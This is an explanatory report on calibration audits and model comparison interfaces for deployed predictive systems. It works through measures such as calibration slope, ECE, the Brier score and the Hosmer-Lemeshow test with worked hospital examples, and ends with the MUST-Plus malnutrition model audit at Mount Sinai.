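# Calibration audits and model comparison interfaces for users and overseers of deployed predictive systems

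## What are a calibration audit and a model comparison interface?

A calibration audit checks a model's predicted probabilities against recorded outcomes to judge whether people can rely on those probabilities. The auditor takes past cases to which the model gave a probability of about 30% and checks whether the event happened in close to 30% of them, then repeats this for the other probabilities. A model comparison interface shows how two or more models behave on the same cases and lets the viewer explore the differences.

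The predictive models in this report assign a number between 0 and 1 to an event that nobody has yet observed, such as a death after surgery, a loan default, a new offence by a released defendant, or rain tomorrow. Many are in routine use. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, most commonly to predict the course or risks of an inpatient's illness.

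### From inputs to recorded outcome

*Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes MUST-Plus, a model that the Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses to find malnourished patients, whom hospitals often fail to diagnose. Every day, the model calculates a predicted probability of malnutrition (also called a predicted risk) for every patient in the hospital. It uses data from the patient's electronic health record, including body mass index, length of stay and blood results such as hemoglobin and albumin. A registered dietitian then examines the patients at higher risk and records a formal assessment, which an auditor can later compare with the prediction.

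Turning a predicted probability into a referral requires a decision threshold, the probability above which someone acts. This threshold is not part of the model. A sensible threshold depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose that acting on a case with the event does good worth B, and acting on a case without it does harm worth H. At a predicted probability p, acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when p is above H / (H + B).

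*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as an example. The model estimates, before an operation, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is advanced surgery when the probability is 10% or above. That threshold treats the benefit of advanced surgery on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of the same surgery on a benign one, since 1 / (1 + 9) is 10%. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a 40% threshold accepts up to 1.5. The range reflects judgments about harm that no data on the model could settle.

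All of this assumes that p is right. If a quarter of the women with a predicted probability of 10% have cancer, a surgeon who follows the 10% rule is unknowingly applying a 25% rule.

### The four results of a yes-or-no decision

Once a threshold turns probabilities into decisions, every case ends in one of four ways. The researchers applied the 10% threshold to 894 women whose tumours surgeons later removed, with these results:

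| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the event that the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of cases without the event that the model does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the event (414 of 578, or 72%). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also produces more false positives.

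People easily confuse sensitivity, the share of patients with malignant tumours whom the model flags, with positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients whose tumours are malignant. Positive predictive value is closer to what a surgeon wants to know about a flagged patient, because nobody knows at the moment of decision whether the tumour is malignant. It also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, which was 49% in this group. If only 50 of 1,000 women had a malignant tumour, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 339 of the 950 women with benign tumours, so only about 12% of the flags would be correct.

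Overall accuracy, the share of cases that the model puts on the correct side of the threshold, is 79% here. This measure can be nearly useless when events are rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornado occasions, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

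### Calibration and discrimination

Each of those figures describes a model at one threshold. Calibration and discrimination describe the predicted probabilities themselves. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the event happens. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

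An invented example shows how calibration differs from ranking, which the AUROC measures. A model gives 100 patients a probability of 80%, and 80 of them have the event. It gives another 100 patients a probability of 20%, and 20 of them have the event. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.80. If every probability is halved, to 40% and 10%, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but the expected number of events falls to 50 while 100 still occur. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 50% would have treated 100 patients before the change and none after it.

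The opposite failure is also possible. A model that gives all 200 patients a probability of 50% is again perfectly calibrated, because half of them have the event, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its predictions don't help decide whom to treat first.

Real models show milder versions of the first failure. ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91 among the 894 women, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. MUST-Plus ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.81) but overestimated their risk. The problem was severe in EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after cardiac surgery. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes how practice and patients changed until predicted mortality was more than double observed mortality.

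Such errors are often easy to correct. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies without rebuilding it. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its predictions moved closer to the observed frequencies. The AUROC could not improve, because the adjustment did not change the patients' ranking. But calibration must be checked before these errors can be corrected, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that studies of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

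### Where calibration checking came from

The practice began with weather forecasting. *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that some forecasts included probabilities and odds more than 200 years ago. In 1920, Cleve Hallenbeck published an early check of the modern kind, a table reproduced in *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bands by probability and counted how many in each band were followed by rain. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. His higher probabilities were generally about ten percentage points too low.

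Thirty years later, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to score forecasters that would not tempt them to "play the system" by forecasting something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed what is now called the Brier score. He also compared the stated probabilities of rain with the observed frequencies in 85 forecasts, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

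The United States began issuing official rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and at first even specialists did not know how far to trust them. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks reconstructs the view of the meteorologist Edward Epstein in 1966. Before seeing any record of results, Epstein thought that when the forecast was 50%, the real chance could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 80%. Records removed most of that doubt. By 1980, half a year of forecasts gave a sample of about 12,000, and the stated probabilities matched the frequency of rain closely enough for people to use them without adjustment.

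The same concern arose in medicine. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that models for detecting disease and sorting patients by risk must provide accurate probabilities, because decisions depend on them. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) cites this argument alongside Brier's work on weather. Machine learning researchers took up the concern later. Around 2000 John Platt's method for turning a classifier's raw scores into probabilities became popular, and in 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana published examples of classifiers whose probabilities were too close to the middle of the scale and others whose probabilities were too extreme.

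### The question each tool answers

An audit checks whether a reader can take a system's predicted probabilities at face value, the question that Epstein faced in 1966. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is not wrong if the day stays dry. Over a long run of such days, rain should fall on about 80% of them. An audit therefore needs many predictions and an outcome for each. The auditor usually presents the result as a calibration plot, a graph of observed frequency against predicted probability, with a few summary numbers.

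A comparison interface shows what another model would have done with the same people. Two models can lead to very different decisions even when their usual scores are nearly equal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a study of 2 million British patients that tested two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, which would slightly favor NICE Framingham if AUROC were the only criterion. But at the traditional risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so many of the extra men it selected had an actual risk below 20%.

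A model comparison interface lets viewers make comparisons like that one themselves, instead of reading a finished result in a journal. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, built with records of American defendants for people who are not experts in algorithms. The method generates a family of models that strike different balances between goals, such as fewer errors overall and more equal errors between racial groups, then displays the models on a screen where people can explore them and choose one. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) cites Google's What-If Tool as another interface that compares outcomes across models, but notes that most fairness dashboards deal with a single model at a time.

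The two tools also differ in the data they need. An audit needs recorded outcomes, but a comparison interface can count how many people each model would flag from the predictions alone, so a hospital can do this before it adopts either model. Finding out which model was right still requires recorded outcomes.

### Who sees what

Developers build the model and can see its inputs, its workings and its results on their test data, but they often can't see what happens after another organisation starts using it. This separation is normal in American hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports, from ASTP figures, that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic records. According to Yu and colleagues, developers also know how to tune an algorithm but little about how their choices affect the people who work with it, and those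 people know their own goals but struggle to see what the algorithm can do.

Users, such as doctors, judges and loan officers, act on individual predictions. For Wilks, the main advantage of a probability is that the forecaster states the chance and leaves the decision maker to weigh the consequences. A user who receives only a flag loses that advantage, because someone else has already weighed them. Users also see outcomes one at a time, and only for some cases. A dietitian who examines only the patients a model refers will see its true and false positives but never its false negatives.

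Overseers decide whether and how an organisation may use the system. They may sit on a hospital committee, in a court administration or at a regulator, and they often share responsibility: three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, according to Healthcare Dive, 82% evaluated accuracy and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after the system went live, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. Overseers usually see a summary that someone else has prepared, but an audit needs the underlying records, with each prediction joined to its outcome. Nearly all the researchers who audited MUST-Plus worked at Mount Sinai's own medical school, and they had these records for tens of thousands of patients. Overseers also may not know what to ask for. *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022) reports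 that when subject-matter experts were offered an "interactive presentation" of a model's performance, none knew precisely what that meant until the interviewer explained it.

The people a prediction is about often see the least, perhaps only the decision. Sometimes a doctor tells them the number, and then its calibration matters to them directly. A model that overestimates the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation gives false hope to couples already under strain, as Van Calster and colleagues noted in 2019. The couple cannot detect the error, because if their doctor quotes a 40% chance and no child is born, they learn almost nothing about whether 40% was correct.

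## How is calibration measured on past predictions?

A clinic with the records of several hundred couples can detect a wrong forecast, which a single couple cannot do. The steps of such an audit are much the same in every field. In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict whether a patient will return as an emergency within 30 days of going home, and an auditor has 1,000 past cases.

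### Assembling the records

Before looking at any results, the auditor defines the outcome and the time window in writing. For "emergency return within 30 days", this includes deciding whether a return to a different hospital counts and how to treat a patient who died at home on day five. The window must match the one the developers used, because a model of 30-day returns will seem to underestimate risk if the auditor counts returns over 90 days.

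The auditor next collects the predictions from old logs, exactly as the model issued them. Running the model again on today's records is easier, but those records may hold test results that arrived after the patient went home, and the supplier may have changed the model since. If a system issues a new prediction every day, as MUST-Plus does, the auditor also needs a rule for choosing one per patient, so that a patient who stays for a month isn't counted thirty times.

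Calibration should be measured on cases that the developers did not use to build the model. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) point out in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, by definition passes two common calibration checks on its own development data, even if the developers left out something important.

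The auditor then joins each prediction to its outcome and counts the cases that have no match. A few corrupted records can make a correct model fail a test. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated a correct model whose data contained some corrupted entries, such as a misplaced decimal point. Stukel's score test, one of the more powerful checks of a logistic model, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. That rate rose to 12% with one corrupted record in a thousand and to 63% with ten.

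In the invented hospital the model issued only three different probabilities, which keeps the arithmetic short:

| Predicted probability | Cases | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 40 | 8% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 60 | 20% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 200 | 20% |

The expected number of events is the sum of the predicted probabilities. The model expected 280 patients to return, and 200 did.

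### Four levels of calibration

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it issues,

P(event | prediction = p) = p

The bar means "among cases where". The formula describes the whole population of cases, but an auditor has only a sample, which causes most of the practical problems.

Medical statisticians often use a four-level scale from Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate. The hospital's model fails even this, because its average prediction is 28% and the base rate is 20%. Weak calibration also requires the right spread, so that predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too close to the base rate. Moderate calibration is the condition in the formula above, under which 30% of patients with a prediction of 30% return. Strong calibration requires predictions to match observed frequencies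 for every combination of characteristics the model uses, such as 70-year-old diabetic men with two earlier admissions.

Strong calibration would be the most useful level of calibration to a patient, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. In one of their simulations, 100 patients were spread over 81 combinations of four characteristics. Many combinations held a single patient, so the observed frequency there could only be 0 or 1. Even when a model was built on 10,000 patients and checked on 10,000 others, its predictions did not match the observed frequency in every combination. The match became nearly perfect only when building and checking the model each used 10 million patients.

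They recommend aiming for moderate calibration and prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model cannot do worse on average than treating everybody or treating nobody, provided the treatment threshold reflects the real harms and benefits. If the threshold is 10%, patients who share a prediction above it have an event rate of at least 10%, so treating them does at least as much good as harm. Patients who share a prediction below it have a lower event rate, so treating them would do more harm than good. The guarantee concerns averages over people with the same prediction, and the model's predictions can still be too high for one kind of patient and too low for another, which is the problem of calibration within groups.

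### Drawing the plot

A calibration plot shows the hospital's three groups as three points, with predictions of 10%, 30% and 70% on the horizontal axis and observed frequencies of 8%, 20% and 50% on the vertical axis. All three points lie below the diagonal, so the model overestimates risk. The curve for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model that underestimated risk, lay almost entirely above the diagonal.

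Each point needs an interval, because a group's observed frequency varies by chance. For a group of n cases with observed frequency f, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

f ± 1.96 × √( f(1 − f) / n )

This gives 5.6% to 10.4% for the 10% group, 15.5% to 24.5% for the 30% group, and 43.1% to 56.9% for the 70% group. The model clearly overpredicts in the 30% and 70% groups, where the intervals are entirely below the predicted rates. In the 70% group, the top of the interval is 13 percentage points below the prediction. The gap in the 10% group could be due to chance, since its interval includes 10% and a perfectly calibrated model would miss by ten or more events in a group like this about one time in six.

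Real models usually give nearly every patient a slightly different prediction, so the auditor has to pool cases with similar predictions to calculate an observed frequency. The traditional method sorts the cases by prediction and divides them into five or ten groups of equal size. Van Calster and colleagues, in their 2024 guidance, note two weaknesses of this method: the plot's appearance depends on where the groups are divided, and people with very different predictions can share a group. A smoothed curve avoids these divisions by using a smoother such as loess to estimate the observed frequency at each predicted probability. The smoother uses cases with similar predictions and gives the closest ones the most weight. The user still has to choose how much to smooth.

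*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) introduced the CORP diagram, in which an algorithm chooses the groups instead of the user. The algorithm sorts cases by prediction and starts with a separate group for each distinct value. Wherever a group has a lower event frequency than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, and it repeats this until no such pairs remain. This assumes only that events do not become rarer as predictions rise. In the hospital example, the frequencies already rise from 8% to 20% to 50%, so the algorithm would merge nothing.

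Some plots have a band around the diagonal instead of an interval around each point. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes these consistency bands, which show where a calibrated forecast's curve would be expected to fall. For 500 cases forecast at 10%, the band runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%, so an observed rate of 8% lies inside it. For 200 cases forecast at 70%, the band runs from about 64% to 76%, so an observed rate of 50% is far outside it.

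### The calibration intercept and slope

Two numbers summarise the height and the tilt of the curve. Both use the logit, or log-odds, of a probability:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The logit is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%. CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical software R, estimates the calibration intercept a from the recorded outcomes with the model

logit( P(event) ) = a + logit(p)

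and the calibration slope b with the model

logit( P(event) ) = c + b × logit(p)

A well-calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Predictions are too high overall if the intercept is negative and too low if it is positive. They are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough if it is above 1.

In the hospital example, the intercept is −0.59, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to −0.41. Multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.56 would bring the expected total down from 280 to 200. The slope is 0.80, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.94, so the predictions are also too extreme. The lowest predictions are, if anything, slightly high, because the general overestimation outweighs the effect of the slope. It is safer to read the intercept and slope together, because a slope of 0.80 by itself would usually suggest that high risks are too high and low risks too low.

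ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 (interval 0.83 to 1.05), so its probabilities were too low overall but had about the right spread. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a model of coronary artery disease that researchers had tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its probabilities were too high overall, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. A slope that low often comes from overfitting, in which a model too complicated for the amount of data picks up chance patterns.

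The sign of the intercept is easy to get backwards. In their methods for the MUST-Plus audit, Liou and colleagues write that an intercept above 0 indicates overestimation, although the usual reading is underestimation. The ratio of observed to expected events is a simple cross-check, because a ratio below 1 always means overestimation. In the hospital example, the ratio is 200 / 280, or 0.71, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.81.

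A model can have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be poorly calibrated at some probabilities. In one of the 2016 simulations, the researchers built a model that ignored a strong interaction between two characteristics. On the data used to build it, the model had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but its smoothed curve bent away from the diagonal.

### Expected calibration error and the trouble with bins

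Machine learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into groups, which they call bins, and compute

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × | fₖ − pₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, N is the total number of cases, fₖ is the observed frequency in the bin and pₖ is its average prediction. For the hospital:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

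On average, then, a patient's prediction differs by eight percentage points from the observed frequency in the patient's group. The ECE does not show whether predictions are too high or too low, so a model that underestimated by the same amounts would have the same score.

The choice of bins can lower or raise the ECE. Bins that are too wide can hide errors because, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, opposite errors within a bin can conceal each other. Suppose 80 patients in the 10% group had returned instead of 40. That group's predictions would be six points too low, the 30% group's would still be ten points too high, and the ECE with three bins would be 0.10. If the auditor put both groups into one bin, its average prediction and observed frequency would both be 17.5%. The ECE would fall to 0.04, although no prediction had changed.

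Bins that are too narrow inflate ECE, because chance gaps between predicted and observed frequencies count as errors. A perfectly calibrated model with the hospital's three predictions would have an average ECE of about 0.017 on 1,000 cases and about 0.05 on 100. With one patient per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1. The hospital's model and a perfectly calibrated one would then both have an ECE of about 0.30.

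Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this distortion by simulating a perfectly calibrated model, based on the outputs of a real image classifier, and drawing a million samples of 200 cases each. With 15 bins of equal width, the most common choice in machine learning, the ECE consistently showed a large error that did not exist. The distortion can also affect practical decisions, such as which recalibration method to use. For each of ten image classifiers, the researchers used different error measures to choose among three methods. Choosing by the standard ECE matched their best estimate of the right choice for three of the ten classifiers, and choosing by an improved version matched it for seven.

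Equal-width bins perform badly partly because predictions tend to cluster. DS-6030's *Predictive Bias and Calibration* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, sorts 2,000 predictions of loan default into such bins. The 0–10% bin holds 1,817 people, and the 80–90% bin holds one. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less distorted results. Their improved measure uses these equal-count bins and keeps adding more as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. Another method, the debiased estimator, estimates how much chance inflates each bin's error and subtracts that amount.

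ECE estimates improve slowly with more data. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand times as much data calls for only ten times as many bins. The worst-case error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes eight times the data. Medical statisticians often avoid bins by using the integrated calibration index, the average distance between each prediction and the smoothed curve, but this index depends on the smoother. An ECE or an index is therefore hard to judge unless the auditor also reports the number of cases and how they were grouped or smoothed.

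### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each prediction pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient with a prediction of 70% who returned adds 0.09 to the sum, and one who did not return adds 0.49. Over the 1,000 patients the sum is 146, so the score is 0.146. That number is hard to interpret alone, but it splits into three parts:

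Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − fₖ)², the average squared gap between prediction and observed frequency. For the hospital it is 0.0112. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − f)², where f is the base rate. It measures how far the model separates patients into groups with different event rates, and higher is better. Here it is 0.0252.
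- Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), or 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It depends only on the base rate, and no model can change it.

So 0.146 = 0.0112 − 0.0252 + 0.16. A model that gave every patient the base rate of 20% would have zero reliability and resolution terms and a score of 0.16. The hospital's model is only 9% better. Perfect recalibration would remove the 0.0112 and bring the score to 0.135. Any further gain would require a model that separates patients better.

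The reliability term squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to large ones than the ECE does. The 70% group accounts for half of the ECE but 71% of the reliability term.

The ECE can also mislead people who use it to choose between models. The useless model that gives everyone 20% has an ECE of zero, which is better than the hospital model's. Its Brier score is worse, at 0.16 compared with 0.146 for the hospital's model (lower is better). The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. But it combines calibration with discrimination, so a good Brier score does not show that a model is well calibrated.

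The three-part split is exact here because everyone in a group has the same prediction. When predictions vary within a bin, the split describes the binned predictions and only approximates the full score. Without bins, the split can be uninformative. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that if every prediction is different, each case forms its own group, so reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty.

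### Why a passed test can mean too little data

Many medical papers reduce calibration to a single statistical test, usually the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It compares observed events O with expected events E in each group:

H = Σ (O − E)² / V

V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in the group, which is the variance that chance alone would produce. The hospital's three groups contribute 2.2, 14.3 and 38.1, which add up to 54.6. With three groups and new data, a calibrated model's total would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the hospital's model fails the test badly.

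Now suppose the auditor had only 100 patients, with the same predictions and the same observed frequencies. The 10% group has 4 events among 50 patients, the 30% group 6 among 30, and the 70% group 10 among 20. Each group's contribution shrinks to a tenth, and the total is 5.5, with a p-value of 0.14. The model therefore passes the test, although its predictions are as far from the observed frequencies as before.

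This misinterpretation is common enough to appear in current research. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, treats a p-value above 0.05 as acceptance of the hypothesis that calibration is good. A high p-value shows only that the test did not detect a problem. In very large samples, the test can have the opposite flaw and detect errors that would change hardly any decisions, such as an observed frequency of 10.1% among a million patients with a prediction of 10%.

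The result of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can also depend on the number of groups. In a cohort of 70,000 hospital patients, Ebrahim found that changing only this number changed whether the model passed. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues advised against using the test, partly because its p-value does not show the size or type of miscalibration.

Some tests are better than Hosmer–Lemeshow, but they need data too. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients because real patients' true risks are never known. When predictions were wrong by one percentage point on average, the better tests that use only predictions and outcomes detected the problem about 40% of the time, compared with 35% for Hosmer–Lemeshow. When predictions were wrong by five points, these better tests detected it 98% of the time. These rates pool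 several sample sizes, so they are a rough guide to any single audit.

### How many events an audit needs

The number of events usually limits an audit more than the number of cases does. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues suggested at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a calibration curve. The hospital's 1,000 cases just meet that standard. If only 3% of patients returned, the auditor would need nearly 6,700 cases to expect 200 events.

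Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show why small audits are unreliable. They took a model that predicts whether patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that it was perfectly calibrated, and simulated 100 audits of 100 patients each. Where the model predicted a risk of 90%, the calibration curves showed observed frequencies from about 60% to 100%. Where it predicted less than 5%, the observed frequencies ranged from about 0% to 30%. Anyone who saw only one of those curves could easily have concluded that a perfectly calibrated model was badly miscalibrated.

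They argue that rules of thumb are only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are distributed. Their method has the auditor choose how narrow the interval for each measure should be, then calculates the required sample:

| Patients in the covid-19 audit | Events | Typical spread of the calibration curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
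| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

They chose a sample of 949 patients, enough for an interval of width 0.3 around the calibration slope. The slope required the most data of all the measures, while the ratio of observed to expected events required only 423 patients. More than doubling the sample to 2,137 would have added little precision. The hospital's interval for the slope, from 0.67 to 0.94, is 0.27 wide, so it also falls just within that target.

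For complicated measures, auditors often calculate intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own cases, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They do this many times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The ADNEX analysis used 1,000 samples, and the MUST-Plus audit used 100.

These intervals treat the model as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that the developers would have produced a somewhat different model from a different sample of patients. In their case study, this variation accounted for 12% of the total uncertainty in the Brier score and 78% of that in the calibration slope. An overseer judging the model already in use can rely on the ordinary interval, but someone who wants to know whether the same development method would work again needs a wider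 interval that includes this variation.

### Correcting the probabilities

An auditor who finds miscalibration can often repair it using the same formulas. Intercept-only recalibration adds the calibration intercept to the logit of every prediction:

logit(new p) = a + logit(p)

Logistic recalibration changes the spread as well:

logit(new p) = c + b × logit(p)

It is almost the same as Platt's method from machine learning. For the hospital, a is −0.59, c is −0.69 and b is 0.80, with these results:

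| Original prediction | Intercept-only | Logistic | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8% |
| 30% | 19.3% | 20.3% | 20% |
| 70% | 56.5% | 49.8% | 50% |

Intercept-only recalibration brings the expected total to 200, so the model has mean calibration. But the lowest predictions are too low and the highest are still too high, because the adjustment doesn't change their spread. Logistic recalibration removes nearly all of this error. A hospital that offers follow-up visits to patients with predictions above 60% would offer them to all 200 patients in the top group before correction and to none of them after either correction.

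Isotonic recalibration is more flexible. It uses the same merging algorithm as the CORP diagram and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of its group, here 8%, 20% and 50%. Silva Filho and colleagues note that it finds the grouping that gives the best Brier score on the data used for the adjustment, as long as observed frequencies rise with the predictions. With few cases, however, it copies chance variation into the new probabilities.

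Ebrahim's simulation with known risks shows how much data recalibration needs. The models were trained on samples of 200 to 3,000 patients, and Ebrahim then recalibrated them on 100 or 500 local patients. When a model had been trained on 500 patients, every type of recalibration on 100 local patients made it worse. In one case, logistic recalibration raised the average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Isotonic recalibration did worst with both 100 and 500 local patients.

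Recalibration helped most when the population had changed. In data from a large stroke trial, 80% of patients in one population died or became dependent, compared with 55% in the other. When models trained on one population were applied to the other, their predictions were off by 20 to 22 points on average. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced that error to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. But for most models trained on 3,000 patients from the same population, recalibration added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error. Ebrahim therefore recommends logistic recalibration, with 500 or more local patients, for models that were trained on few patients or are moving to a different population. A model trained on many patients from the same population is better left alone.

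If the model weighs patients' characteristics wrongly, recalibration is not enough. Developers then have to re-estimate the weights, as they did for the coronary model in Innsbruck, which requires a larger sample. Whichever correction they choose, they have to check the new probabilities on later patients. Isotonic recalibration, for example, would match the hospital's 1,000 patients perfectly even if part of the pattern among them was chance.

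## What have calibration audits of deployed systems found?

When Mount Sinai's researchers audited MUST-Plus, the hospital group's malnutrition model, they fitted their correction to patients admitted in 2021 and 2022 and tested it on patients admitted between January and September 2023. Liou and colleagues note that only a few studies of models built on health records have measured performance after deployment. Researchers have also closely examined two better-known systems: a sepsis alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals, and the tool the federal prison service uses to estimate who will reoffend. Both give a score rather than a probability, so an auditor first has to decide what the score should match.

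### MUST-Plus at Mount Sinai

MUST-Plus had been running at five hospitals since 2020. The auditors had data on 49,652 patients from the first two years and 17,278 from 2023. Dietitians diagnosed malnutrition in just under a quarter of the patients in each period. For each hospital stay, the auditors compared the highest predicted probability with the dietitian's next assessment.

The calibration intercept was −1.17 and the slope 1.37, so the predicted probabilities were much too high overall and too close together. They differed from the smoothed observed frequencies by an average of 19 percentage points. The overestimation was worse for women (intercept −1.49) than for men (−0.88), although a smaller share of women were malnourished (21% compared with 27%). The difference between Black and white patients was smaller, with intercepts of −1.07 and −1.17.

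Liou and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed since the developers built the model. The auditors' choice of predictions may also have contributed to the overestimation, because the highest of ten daily predictions is usually above a patient's typical one. The error in the daily prediction a dietitian reads may therefore be smaller than the intercept indicates.

Logistic recalibration removed nearly all of the measured error, but it also changed which patients the model flagged:

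| | Original model | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | −1.17 | −0.07 |
| Calibration slope | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| Average distance from the smoothed curve | 19 points | 1 point |
| Largest distance from the smoothed curve | 26 points | 3 points |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 35% |
| Specificity | 74% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 60% |

Among 1,000 patients, including 240 who are malnourished, the original model would flag about 180 of the malnourished patients and miss 60. The recalibrated model would flag 84 and miss 156, but it would wrongly flag only about 53 well-nourished patients instead of 198. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 80%, even though the number of missed patients more than doubled.

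Sensitivity fell because recalibration lowered most of the predicted probabilities while the decision thresholds stayed the same. Each hospital flagged patients above a threshold between 44% and 58%, which it had chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity on the original, inflated scale. As a rough estimate, using the reported intercept and slope as a correction formula lowers an original prediction of 50% to 24% and one of about 70% to 50%. A hospital with a 50% threshold would therefore stop flagging patients whose original predictions were between 50% and about 70%.

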